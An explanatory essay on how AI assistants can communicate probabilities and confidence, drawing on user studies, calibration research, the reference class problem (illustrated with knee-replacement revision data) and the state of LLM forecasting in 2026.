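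The third part was an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared in one of six formats:

- no indicator
- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
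- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, among other things, on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The first value was calculated from the published test statistics.

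| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, high rather than low confidence | 0.17 |
| Perceived accuracy, right rather than wrong answer | 0.16 |
| Initial trust, confidence label rather than percentage | 0.13 |
| Initial trust, source icons rather than percentage | 0.16 |
| Initial trust, gardening rather than medical answer | 0.25 |
| Trust after learning the truth, right rather than wrong answer | 1.94 |

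Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to their trust.

Showing high rather than low confidence had a surprisingly small effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On average, they rated answers with a low-confidence indicator 3.62 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77. Both averages are on the "accurate" side of the scale, although an answer with 30% confidence is more likely wrong than right. The averages combine all the confidence formats, but the gap did not differ significantly between formats. People may have judged the answers mainly by how plausible they looked, and they had no decision to make that would have given them a reason to study the indicator.

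The experiment measured perceived accuracy and trust, but not what participants thought "85%" meant, so the evidence on conflicting readings comes from the eight interviews. The interviews show that these readings exist, but not how common each one is.

### How a model produces a confidence figure

Developers can get a confidence figure from a model in two main ways, one of which is to ask for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompts the model for a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely its answer is to be correct, and describes 70 as "moderately confident". Even this careful prompt defines the number as both a chance of being correct and a strength of confidence.

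The other way is to calculate the AI's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so a developer can calculate the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The better method depends on the model and the task, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes.

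The chance of an event and an AI's confidence in its answer can differ greatly. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley's *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied an AI that had to pick out puzzle pieces from a human partner's descriptions. Its token probabilities implied 97% confidence on average, but only 53% of its choices were right. When the researchers instead asked for a probability for each candidate piece, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15.

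Both figures can change while the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models to four sets of questions and changed only the text that came before each answer. The average token score of these answers was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which method looked better calibrated.

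Most of that result concerns token probabilities, but Kim and Kang also found that stated confidence depends on details that should not matter. They gave the models answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. On trivia questions, the models gave the dataset's standard form of a correct answer 11 percentage points more confidence than another accepted form. They gave correct answers only about 6 points more than plausible wrong ones, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same confidence.

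The confidence a model reports also depends on how the request is presented. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared different wordings of the request for confidence and found that larger models gave more stable figures. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. According to Kim and Kang's summary, a chat model is more confident in the answer when it is presented as its own.

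This sensitivity arises because a model generates its confidence figure as it generates any other text, by continuing what came before, so a different request gives it different text to continue. The figure can still reflect an internal evaluation of the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but the wording affects how the model turns that evaluation into a number.

The exact effect sizes may not apply to commercial assistants, because Kim and Kang's main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave short answers, though the effect on token scores also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Still, a team that changes its prompt after measuring calibration has to measure it again, even if developers have trained the model to state its confidence.

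### What users infer without a number

Most answers come without a confidence figure, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's explanations of its answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The model was GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Participants could not see its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

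People generally overestimated how accurate the models were, and their estimates were less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence (the *calibration gap*). Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well (the *discrimination gap*). In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. Users' estimates were higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

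The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers selected questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of them right, so users used to better performance would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers. The selection can't easily explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Users were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

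This is encouraging, but Steyvers and colleagues simulated the matching by selecting from existing responses rather than testing an assistant that generated its own wording. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate either. The models are now several generations old, so the gaps have probably changed in size.

Poelitz and colleagues show that the effect of expressing doubt depends heavily on which answers the doubt is attached to. They asked 210 people to judge recorded moves from the puzzle task. Among people who could not see the board, those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves. That fell to 36% when the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and an expression of doubt on wrong moves. The researchers could place these doubts accurately because they knew which moves were wrong. When they instead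 placed them according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only weakly related to its errors, the doubts could do more harm than good.

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" avoids this difficulty because it applies to every answer, but that also means it can't help a user decide which answer to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better for people who use chatbots for health information. In the preregistered experiment with 500 American adults, 116 saw only the usual disclaimer. The other 384 first read cards describing particular risks, with example conversations. Some cards focused on health risks, and some came with explanations of how language models work.

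The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (*d* = −0.45), and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones (*d* = −0.26). Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. Neither the cards nor the explanations made people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages come from one question about how people felt, so their actual decisions may have improved without their noticing. Many participants commented that they would be cautious, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

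Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt to a chatbot leads to harm, since people can ask anything and the answers vary. This is convincing for chatbot use as a whole, which is far too broad a reference class, but less so for a narrow class such as questions about the standard dose of common medicines, where a developer can count the wrong answers.

### Stating both numbers

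Suppose an assistant has a figure of 1 in 10 for the share of people who get nausea from a medicine. It is 80% confident that this figure is right. If the figure is wrong, the assistant has confused the standard dose with a higher one, and the true risk is 1 in 3. The patient's overall chance of nausea is the average of the two risks, weighted by how probable each one is:

0.8 × 1/10 + 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.08 + 0.067 ≈ 0.147, or about 15%

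If the patient has to decide immediately and can't learn anything more, 15% is the right number to use. In most other situations, merging the two numbers hides useful information.

Combining the chance of an event and the AI's confidence into one number hides whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose the patient will accept any risk below 20%. She hears "15%" and takes the medicine. If the two were stated separately, she would know there is a one in five chance that the risk is 1 in 3, which she would refuse, and that checking the leaflet could settle which risk applies. The same "15%" could also have come from a large trial of exactly her dose, in which case checking would be a waste of time.

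Combining the two into one probability also hides what will happen in a group. A clinic that gives the medicine to 300 patients should expect 44 cases of nausea on average, but it will see either about 30 or about 100. If it prepares for 44 and the assistant is wrong, it will have less than half of what it needs.

Someone given only the 15% also can't work out how to update it after seeing what happens to a patient. If the first patient gets nausea, the probability that the assistant's figure is wrong rises from 20% to about 45%, and the next patient's risk rises from 15% to about 21%.

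Stating "10% risk, 80% confidence" is not enough either. A user might multiply the numbers and get 8%, which assumes that there is no risk if the assistant is wrong. The combined chance depends on what the risk would be in that case. It would be about 15%, well above the assistant's 10%, if that risk were 1 in 3, but only 9% if it were 1 in 20.

The words "sure" and "chance" only partly separate confidence in an answer from the chance of an event. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that speakers use "I am 90% sure" mainly for gaps in their knowledge and "I'd say there is a 90% chance" mainly for events that vary at random. They found this pattern in two years of *New York Times* articles, and in experiments listeners inferred different reasoning from the two forms. But they also point out that someone who sees a 90% chance that their own answer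 is correct may be thinking of how often they are right when they feel this confident. In that case, "chance" describes confidence in an answer, and the reference class is the answers the person gives with similar confidence.

The choice between words like "chance" and "sure" is also a weak signal. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, asked 192 people to rate eight sentences that all gave 80% for rain tomorrow. One four-point scale ran from thinking about the current signs to thinking about how often it rains after such signs. Sentences with "chance" or "probability" scored only 0.13 points closer to the second end than sentences with "sure" or "certain". Replacing "I am" or "I think" with "it is" or "there is" made the sentences seem 0.99 points more objective on a different scale, a much larger effect. An assistant that presents its own guess as "there is an 80%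 chance" therefore makes the guess sound more factual but does little to show that the number is a share of similar cases.

It is safer to say explicitly what each number is about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does something similar by using separate scales for likelihood and confidence. In the nausea example, the answer could be:

"About 10 of every 100 adults who start this medicine at the standard dose get nausea in the first 12 weeks. This figure is from memory, and I think there is an 80% chance it is right. If I have confused it with the figure for the higher dose, the number is about 33 of every 100. You can check the figure in the leaflet for your dose."

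The wording makes clear that the first number is a count of people and the second is the AI's confidence in that figure. The user also learns how bad the alternative is and how to rule it out. None of the studies above tested this wording, and four sentences may be too many for a minor side effect. The 80% belongs there only if the developer has checked that figures given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Otherwise, "I am working from memory and could be wrong" is more honest.

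## Choosing the class of cases behind the number

Suppose a 52-year-old man asks an AI assistant how likely his new knee is to need replacing. The assistant could answer 4% or 35%, and both figures could come from the same study. The man belongs to many reference classes, such as people with artificial knees, men with artificial knees, and men who got one in their early fifties. The rate differs between classes, so the assistant has to choose a class before it can give a rate.

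### One study, many risks

In *The effect of patient age at intervention on risk of implant revision*, Bayliss, Culliford and colleagues (2017) used British medical records to follow 54,276 people who had a total knee replacement between 1991 and 2011. They studied the risk of *revision*, a further operation to replace all or part of the artificial joint.

| Age and sex at the first operation | Time window | Share needing revision |
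|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 50 or over | 10 years | 3.9% |
| Everyone aged 50 or over | 20 years | 10.3% |
| Men and women over 70 | Rest of life | about 5% |
| Men and women aged 60 | Rest of life | about 15% |
| Women aged 50–54 | Rest of life | about 20% |
| Men aged 50–54 | Rest of life | 35.0% |

The 35% lifetime figure is nine times the 3.9% ten-year figure. Its 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is 30.9–39.1%. The ten-year figure mostly describes older people, since the average patient was 70. Implants lasted less well in men and in patients in their fifties, so this man's ten-year risk is presumably above 3.9%. It must also be below his 35% lifetime risk.

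The paper gives the lifetime risk for the youngest men as 35% in its abstract and results but as 24% in its discussion. The higher figure fits better with the rest of the paper, which puts men's risk at about 1.7 times women's and women's risk at "15% lower". Rates of 35% for men and 20% for women match both statements if "15% lower" means 15 percentage points. A relative reduction of 15% would leave women at about 30%, too high for the 1.7 ratio. If the men's rate were 24%, that ratio would put the women's at about 14%, only 10 points lower.

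Bayliss and colleagues estimated lifetime risk by combining yearly revision rates with national death rates. For each year, they removed the patients expected to die and added up the revisions expected among the rest. "Rest of life" therefore covers many more years for a man of 52 than for a woman of 80. Of the hip and knee patients who died during the study, 98% still had their original implant. The extra years explain part of the gap between 5% and 35%, but younger patients also had higher revision rates at every point after surgery.

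The 35% is partly a projection, because the man may live another 30 years and nobody's records covered much more than 20. The average follow-up for knees was 5.2 years. Bayliss and colleagues warn that the true figure for young patients could be higher. They also say they may have inflated the lifetime risks by using the general population's death rates, which are higher than those of joint patients. That seems backwards, since assuming too many deaths leaves too few people alive to need a revision.

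### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*. He wrote that every individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). Smith's chance of living to 61 depends on whether he is classed with Englishmen aged 50 or with people who have consumption.

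The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a frequency, named the *reference class problem*. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the man with the new knee, this means using statistics for men aged 50–54 rather than for patients in general.

Reichenbach's rule also explains what is wrong with some stereotypes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) recounts how a white woman at a Washington club handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few members were, so race alone may have made her guess seem reasonable. But the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not. She had used a broad class when his lack of a uniform, which was obvious, would have put him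 in a narrower one.

The rule fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only 10 paid to enter. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

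These numbers happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so one payer belongs to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 11 or more people had paid, the numbers would not determine whether he was one of them. Reichenbach had already noticed the general problem that the rates in two overlapping classes don't determine the rate where they overlap, and he advised collecting more cases there.

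Philosophers often treated all this as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every interpretation that offers useful guidance:

- The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities.
- The logical interpretation measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence you include.
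- The propensity interpretation measures the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features define the set-up.
- The degree-of-belief interpretation avoids the problem if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable. But then 2% and 90% are equally good answers about the knee. If beliefs have to fit known frequencies, somebody must say which frequencies.

Vranas argues that a degree of belief needs no reference class, but the man wants a belief with good grounds, and those grounds come from evidence about other people's knees. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling individual probabilities degrees of belief does not solve the reference class problem, because the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain them.

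Hájek's own solution is that probabilities are always conditional, so a patient has a probability of revision only given some condition, such as being a man of 50–54. That removes the puzzle of which number is the true one, but he concedes that it does not tell anyone which condition to use when making a decision.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and denies that there is a reference class problem. In this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which simplifies a situation into a description and then turns the description into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors, for example, told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the rate. Even the class doesn't determine the number, since two doctors could use the same description and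 get different numbers from different tables. Höltgen advises choosing a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases you care about.

Someone still has to decide which sets to care about, so the problem remains in another form. That decision is easier for an assistant's developer, who can check its answers separately for men, women and people in their fifties. The approach helps the man less, because he is deciding about only one or two knees. Höltgen concedes that calibration can't be expected over a few serious decisions.

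Roth and Tolbert also think that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions. Suppose two models are both right on average for men, for women and for every age group, but for 1,000 patients one predicts a 10% risk and the other 30%. Those patients form a reference class of their own. If 280 of them need a revision, the first model is wrong about that class, and its developer can correct the model. Repeating this process leaves fewer and fewer patients about whom the models disagree. It requires recorded outcomes, which take years to collect for knee replacements.

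An adviser who tells the man "Your risk is 35%" is claiming more than anyone knows about him. The adviser can instead give a figure that others can check, such as "35% of men who have the operation at 50–54". Some classes are better than others. If the adviser knows the man's age and knows that age matters, a class that ignores it is a poor basis for his decision. Two competent advisers can still give different numbers, and the man can compare them only if each adviser names the class.

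### What narrowing costs

Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics because narrower classes contain fewer cases. In an invented example, a registry lists 10,000 knee patients, 20 of whom match the man's age, sex, weight, job and implant.

| | Looser matches | Close matches |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 20 |
| Revisions within ten years | 400 | 3 |
| Rate | 4% | 15% |
| 95% interval | 3.6–4.4% | 5–36% |

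One fewer revision among the close matches would have made the rate 10%, and one more would have made it 20%. Measuring a 15% rate to within about five percentage points takes roughly 200 patients. Classes also shrink quickly as an adviser adds details. If each detail halves the group, nine details reduce 10,000 patients to about 20.

The looser class gives a precise figure that may not apply to the man. A 95% interval accounts for chance in the sample, but not for differences between him and the people in it. The ten-year figure from Bayliss and colleagues has an interval of only 3.6–4.2%, yet it is probably too low for him.

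The 15% rate is also not proof that close matches do worse. If their true risk were 4%, a group of 20 would still have three or more revisions about 4% of the time. That is unusual enough to take seriously, but it doesn't justify telling someone his risk is 15%.

An adviser can also combine the two classes by treating the general rate as if it came from a certain number of additional close matches. If the general rate counts for 50 patients, it contributes two revisions (4% of 50), and the combined rate is:

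(3 + 2) / (20 + 50) ≈ 7%

Counting the general rate as 20 patients gives 9.5%, and counting it as 200 gives 5%. It should get more weight if revision rates vary little between similar groups, which can be checked in the rest of the registry. The 7% is more stable than the 15% and fits the man better than the 4%, but an assistant should present it as an estimate.

### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied why forecasts go wrong. People planning a project usually take an *inside view*, thinking through its particular steps and obstacles. An *outside view* starts from how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Tversky found that people neglect this record and so underestimate costs, delays and risks.

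A 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh shows the difference. The planners forecast a cost of £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Consultants used the record of similar projects to calculate that an 80% chance of staying within budget would require £400 million. The line opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

The outside-view estimate was closer but still much too low. The consultants had warned that this might happen, because their guidelines were meant for projects that had reached the decision to build, and the tram was at an earlier stage. A forecaster who takes an outside view still has to choose the right class.

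In the knee example, the inside view might be that the man is slim and careful and has an excellent surgeon, so his implant should last. These details may be true and relevant, but many of the men who needed a revision presumably had encouraging details too, and the 35% already includes those men.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the two views in a 1977 report on intuitive prediction. Start with the average for the class, then move towards the expert's own estimate only as far as the expert's record justifies. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The editor can tell which of two books will sell better 80% of the time. The weight on the editor's estimate is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives:

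4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

An editor who was right only half the time would get no weight at all, leaving the average of 4,000.

The formula is for quantities such as sales, but it works as a rough guide to risks. Suppose a surgeon puts the man's lifetime risk at 10% and, when comparing two patients, is right 60% of the time about which will keep an implant longer. The surgeon's estimate gets a weight of 0.2, so the adjusted risk is 35 + 0.2 × (10 − 35) = 30%. An AI assistant that adjusts a base rate for someone's fitness or job needs similar evidence that its adjustments improve accuracy.

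### Choosing a class after seeing the number

A clinic that wants to sell knee replacements can truthfully tell the man that only 3.9% of patients need a revision within ten years. Someone who wants to talk him out of the operation can also truthfully say that a third of men his age eventually need a revision. Each has picked the class and time window that suit their conclusion. Forecasters call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with a more convenient one.

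Searching for a striking class can also mislead honest people. In the invented registry, a group of 20 patients with a true risk of 4% has about a 4% chance of showing a rate of 15% or more. Someone who looks at ten separate groups like this has about a 36% chance of finding at least one with a rate that high. If they report only that group, the reader can't tell that the others looked normal.

The choice of reference class can affect how long someone spends in prison. Customs officers caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin through New York's JFK airport in December 1991, and his sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. At one hearing, prosecutors estimated that amount from the quantities found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport over the same period. Legal scholars have argued ever since about whether that was the right class and, if so, why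 nationality should define it.

The best protection against picking a class for the answer it gives is to choose the class before looking at its rate, using reasons that would still apply if the rate were different. Age passes this test for knee replacements because younger patients have more years ahead of them and higher revision rates throughout. If the adviser has already seen the numbers, the next best option is to show the results for every reasonable class. An assistant that tends to agree with its users may especially need these precautions, since it could easily settle on the class that gives the answer they hope for.

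### How language models handle base rates

Developers of forecasting systems already tell models to take the outside view. According to the prompts in *Forecast-Dojo* and *AlphaBet*, this keeps a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating the forecast. Both refer to "the relevant reference class", as if there were only one, and their instructions for this step don't include a way to find it.

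Such instructions may not help much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions about real events. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. Asking models to start with the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, and a prompt about multiple reference classes improved it by 0.004, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning made forecasts clearly worse, by 0.03.

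The models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. The study also measured only the accuracy of the final forecasts, not the choice of class, so a model could have followed the instruction and still started from a badly chosen class.

A model without data for a narrow class may fill in the rate from memory. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 178 statistics, many of them for unusual groups such as American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Across six models, an estimate was about as accurate as one based on five real cases drawn from the group. On health statistics, OpenAI's o4-mini beat an estimate based on five cases 74% of the time, but one based on 30 cases only 38% of the time. On salaries, the figures were 37% and 9%. Current models may be more accurate, but by this measure the 20 close matches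 in the registry were a better guide than a model's guess.

Using a rate that someone has supplied seems easier. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates about men and women in different professions fairly accurately. They then judged a person who did the same to be incompetent and immoral. The study doesn't show whether this affects medical advice, but a model that avoided taking sex into account in the knee example would miss a difference of 15 percentage points.

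*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models choose the right cases. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict people's risks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The programs were meant to predict risk without an intervention, but the data included people who had received one.

Suppose half of a group of similar patients get intensive care, which cuts their risk from 30% to 10%. The recorded rate for the whole group is 20%, which is too low for a patient deciding whether to go without the care. The right class is the untreated patients, provided they don't differ from the treated ones in some important way missing from the data.

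Without a hint, none of the six models tested in August 2026 handled this correctly in the child welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models tested in September did so in 23% of child welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99–100% of all responses were correct. The newest models were nearly always correct when the prompt simply described how past decisions had affected outcomes.

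In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the program did not account for this properly. Users may not catch such mistakes. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices about matters such as outcome measures and target populations.

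The knee data can mislead in the same way. The people who had surgery at 60 include many whose knees were still tolerable at 52, so they are a different class from people who needed the operation at 52 and put it off. A man of 52 who sees a lifetime revision risk of 35% for surgery at his age and about 15% at 60 therefore can't conclude from those figures that waiting eight years would cut his own risk by more than half. Low revision rates in older patients may also partly reflect decisions not to operate again on frail people, so a 5% revision rate does not mean that 95% of the knees work well.

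These studies test whether models use base rates, estimate them or identify the right target in a dataset. None measures which class a model picks when a lay user asks an ordinary question and several classes are defensible. Until a study measures this, giving the model an explicit procedure for choosing the class is safer than relying on its judgement.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps apply Reichenbach's rule to the man's question.

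1. **Fix the target event and the time window.** "Need replacing" becomes "need revision surgery". The rest of his life is the natural window for someone of 52, though he may also care about the next ten years. The assistant should check whether he has already had the operation, since a knee that has lasted eight years belongs to a different class from a new one.

2. **List the classes that his details allow.** These include all patients with a total knee replacement, men, people aged 50–54, men aged 50–54, patients with the same implant and patients of the same surgeon. The list should come before any search for the rates.

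3. **Drop the classes without data.** Bayliss and colleagues had no information on implant type or the reason for surgery, so their study can't supply a rate for men his age with his implant. These details may still matter, and the assistant can mention them as things to ask the surgeon about. If no class is left, he is asking about an event without close precedents, which needs a different approach.

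4. **Take the narrowest class with a usable interval.** An interval is usable if its two ends would lead to the same decision. For men aged 50–54 it is about 31–39%. That is precise enough for a man who would postpone surgery at any risk above 25%, but not for one whose limit is 35%. If the interval is too wide, a broader class or a combined estimate may be more useful.

5. **Ask for a missing detail if it would change the decision.** If the man had not given his age, the lifetime risk could have been anywhere from about 5% to 35%, so the assistant would have to ask. Someone of 52 who did not mention their sex could face a risk of about 20% or 35%. The assistant should ask if the person's limit is 25%, but has no need to if they would accept either risk.

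6. **Name a second class if its figure is materially different.** The man will probably come across the claim that about 4% of artificial knees need a revision within ten years. Unless the assistant explains that this covers a shorter period and mostly older patients, he may think that one of the two numbers is a mistake.

The steps lead to a lifetime risk of about 35 in 100 for men who had the operation at 50–54, with the ten-year figure of about 4 in 100 for comparison. Both figures come from British operations no later than 2011. If a newer registry has figures for men his age with his type of implant, the assistant should return to the third step and use those instead.

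## Giving a probability for an event with no close precedents

The man with the new knee could learn from thousands of earlier patients. But users also ask AI assistants who will win an election, whether a war will end this year, how a court will rule or whether their own business will last. Earlier elections and businesses are often too few or too different to establish a rate. Suppose a woman wants to open a board-game café in a small town and asks how likely it is to be open in three years. An assistant that answers "30%" can't cite the results of 100 similar cafés to support that number.

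### What 30% means for a unique event

One way to define the probability of an event with no close precedents is through a bet, as Murphy and Winkler did for rain in 1971. A 30% chance of rain means that the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for sure or ten dollars if it rains. In the passage that Gigerenzer and colleagues quote, Murphy and Winkler add that the forecast is "for the unique situation" and not for a large collection of similar ones. The definition therefore works as well for one café as for rain.

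Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that a weather forecaster's accuracy still depends on a class of events, such as all the days with a rain forecast. If the café closes after a year, that doesn't show whether 30% was a better forecast than 60%.

Bayesians, who hold that people should revise their degrees of belief as evidence comes in, can accept both points. In their view, "30%" has a meaning without a reference class, and the forecaster's past results are evidence about whether to believe it. Suppose 45% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance have happened. When the forecaster next says "30%", a listener who knows nothing else about the event should put its chance at about 45%.

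The Brier score shows how the two sides fit together. If the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, someone who believes *p* but says *q* expects this squared gap as a penalty:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.25 for reporting 10%. Honest reporting therefore minimizes the expected penalty even for a unique event, but it takes many events to find out whether the forecaster's beliefs are accurate.

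Past results help the woman with the café decide whether to believe the number, but the bet is not much help. Many people who believe 30% would still prefer a certain $2.50 to the gamble, so their choices don't reveal their beliefs exactly. A language model has no money to lose, so its indifference is hypothetical. The bet is more useful to the person who specifies the answer, who has to decide exactly what would make it pay out, such as whether "open in three years" includes a café that has moved or changed owners.

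### The forecaster's record as a class

When an event has no close precedents, a model can use its own forecasts as the reference class, as in "Of the events to which I give 30%, about 3 in 10 happen." Gigerenzer and colleagues used the same kind of class when they suggested explaining a 30% chance of rain as "3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction". The events in the class can be as different as a verdict and a product launch, because they only need to share the 30% forecast.

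Suppose a system has given 30% to 200 events whose outcomes are now known, and 58 of them happened. That is 29%. If the true rate is 30%, the typical sampling error is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percentage points

The one-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 35%, so the system's developer can fairly say "about 3 in 10". With only 20 events, the typical error would be about 10 points, and a result of 6 out of 20 would be consistent with true rates from roughly 15% to 50%.

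This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. If the 200 forecasts consist of ten questions on each of 20 elections, and the winning party in each election determines all ten answers, the record provides only about as much evidence as 20 independent forecasts.

A model's forecasting record is useful only if somebody saved the forecasts before the outcomes were known and the record is recent. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Replacing the model or changing its prompt can also make the old record irrelevant.

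Finally, the record must cover similar questions. The 58 events could be 30 of 150 product launches and 28 of 50 court cases. The system would then look calibrated overall, although the events it gave a 30% chance happened 20% of the time for launches and 56% of the time for court cases.

Forecasters can be reliable for one kind of event but not for a closely related one. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 forecasters in St. Louis. The forecasts for rain at a particular point were "quite reliable", but when the same people forecast rain *somewhere* in the area, their average probability was considerably lower than how often it rained.

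A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing very little. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* points out that someone who always gives the long-term frequency of rain is calibrated. Similarly, if half of new cafés survive for three years, an assistant that tells every owner 50% will be calibrated even if it knows nothing about their cafés. Its record supports the 50% figure but doesn't show that it can tell which cafés are more likely to survive.

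### How well language models forecast in 2026

At the end of 2025, the evidence suggested that language models were poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested frontier models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people trade on the outcomes of events. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than forecasting the base rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, typically score 0.15–0.20 on similar questions. Their probabilities differ from observed frequencies by only about 3–5 percentage points on average. The human figures come from other questions, so the comparison is rough.

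Accuracy has improved quickly since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern "novel, one-off events". The institute cautions that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, reasonably objects in *Not So Fast* that a comparison with such an old human baseline is unfair.

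Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question when both teams answered the same questions. That difference could easily be chance. The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Most of the best forecasting bots are specialised systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. He considers it an open question how far the bots' success extends to less traditional forecasting questions.

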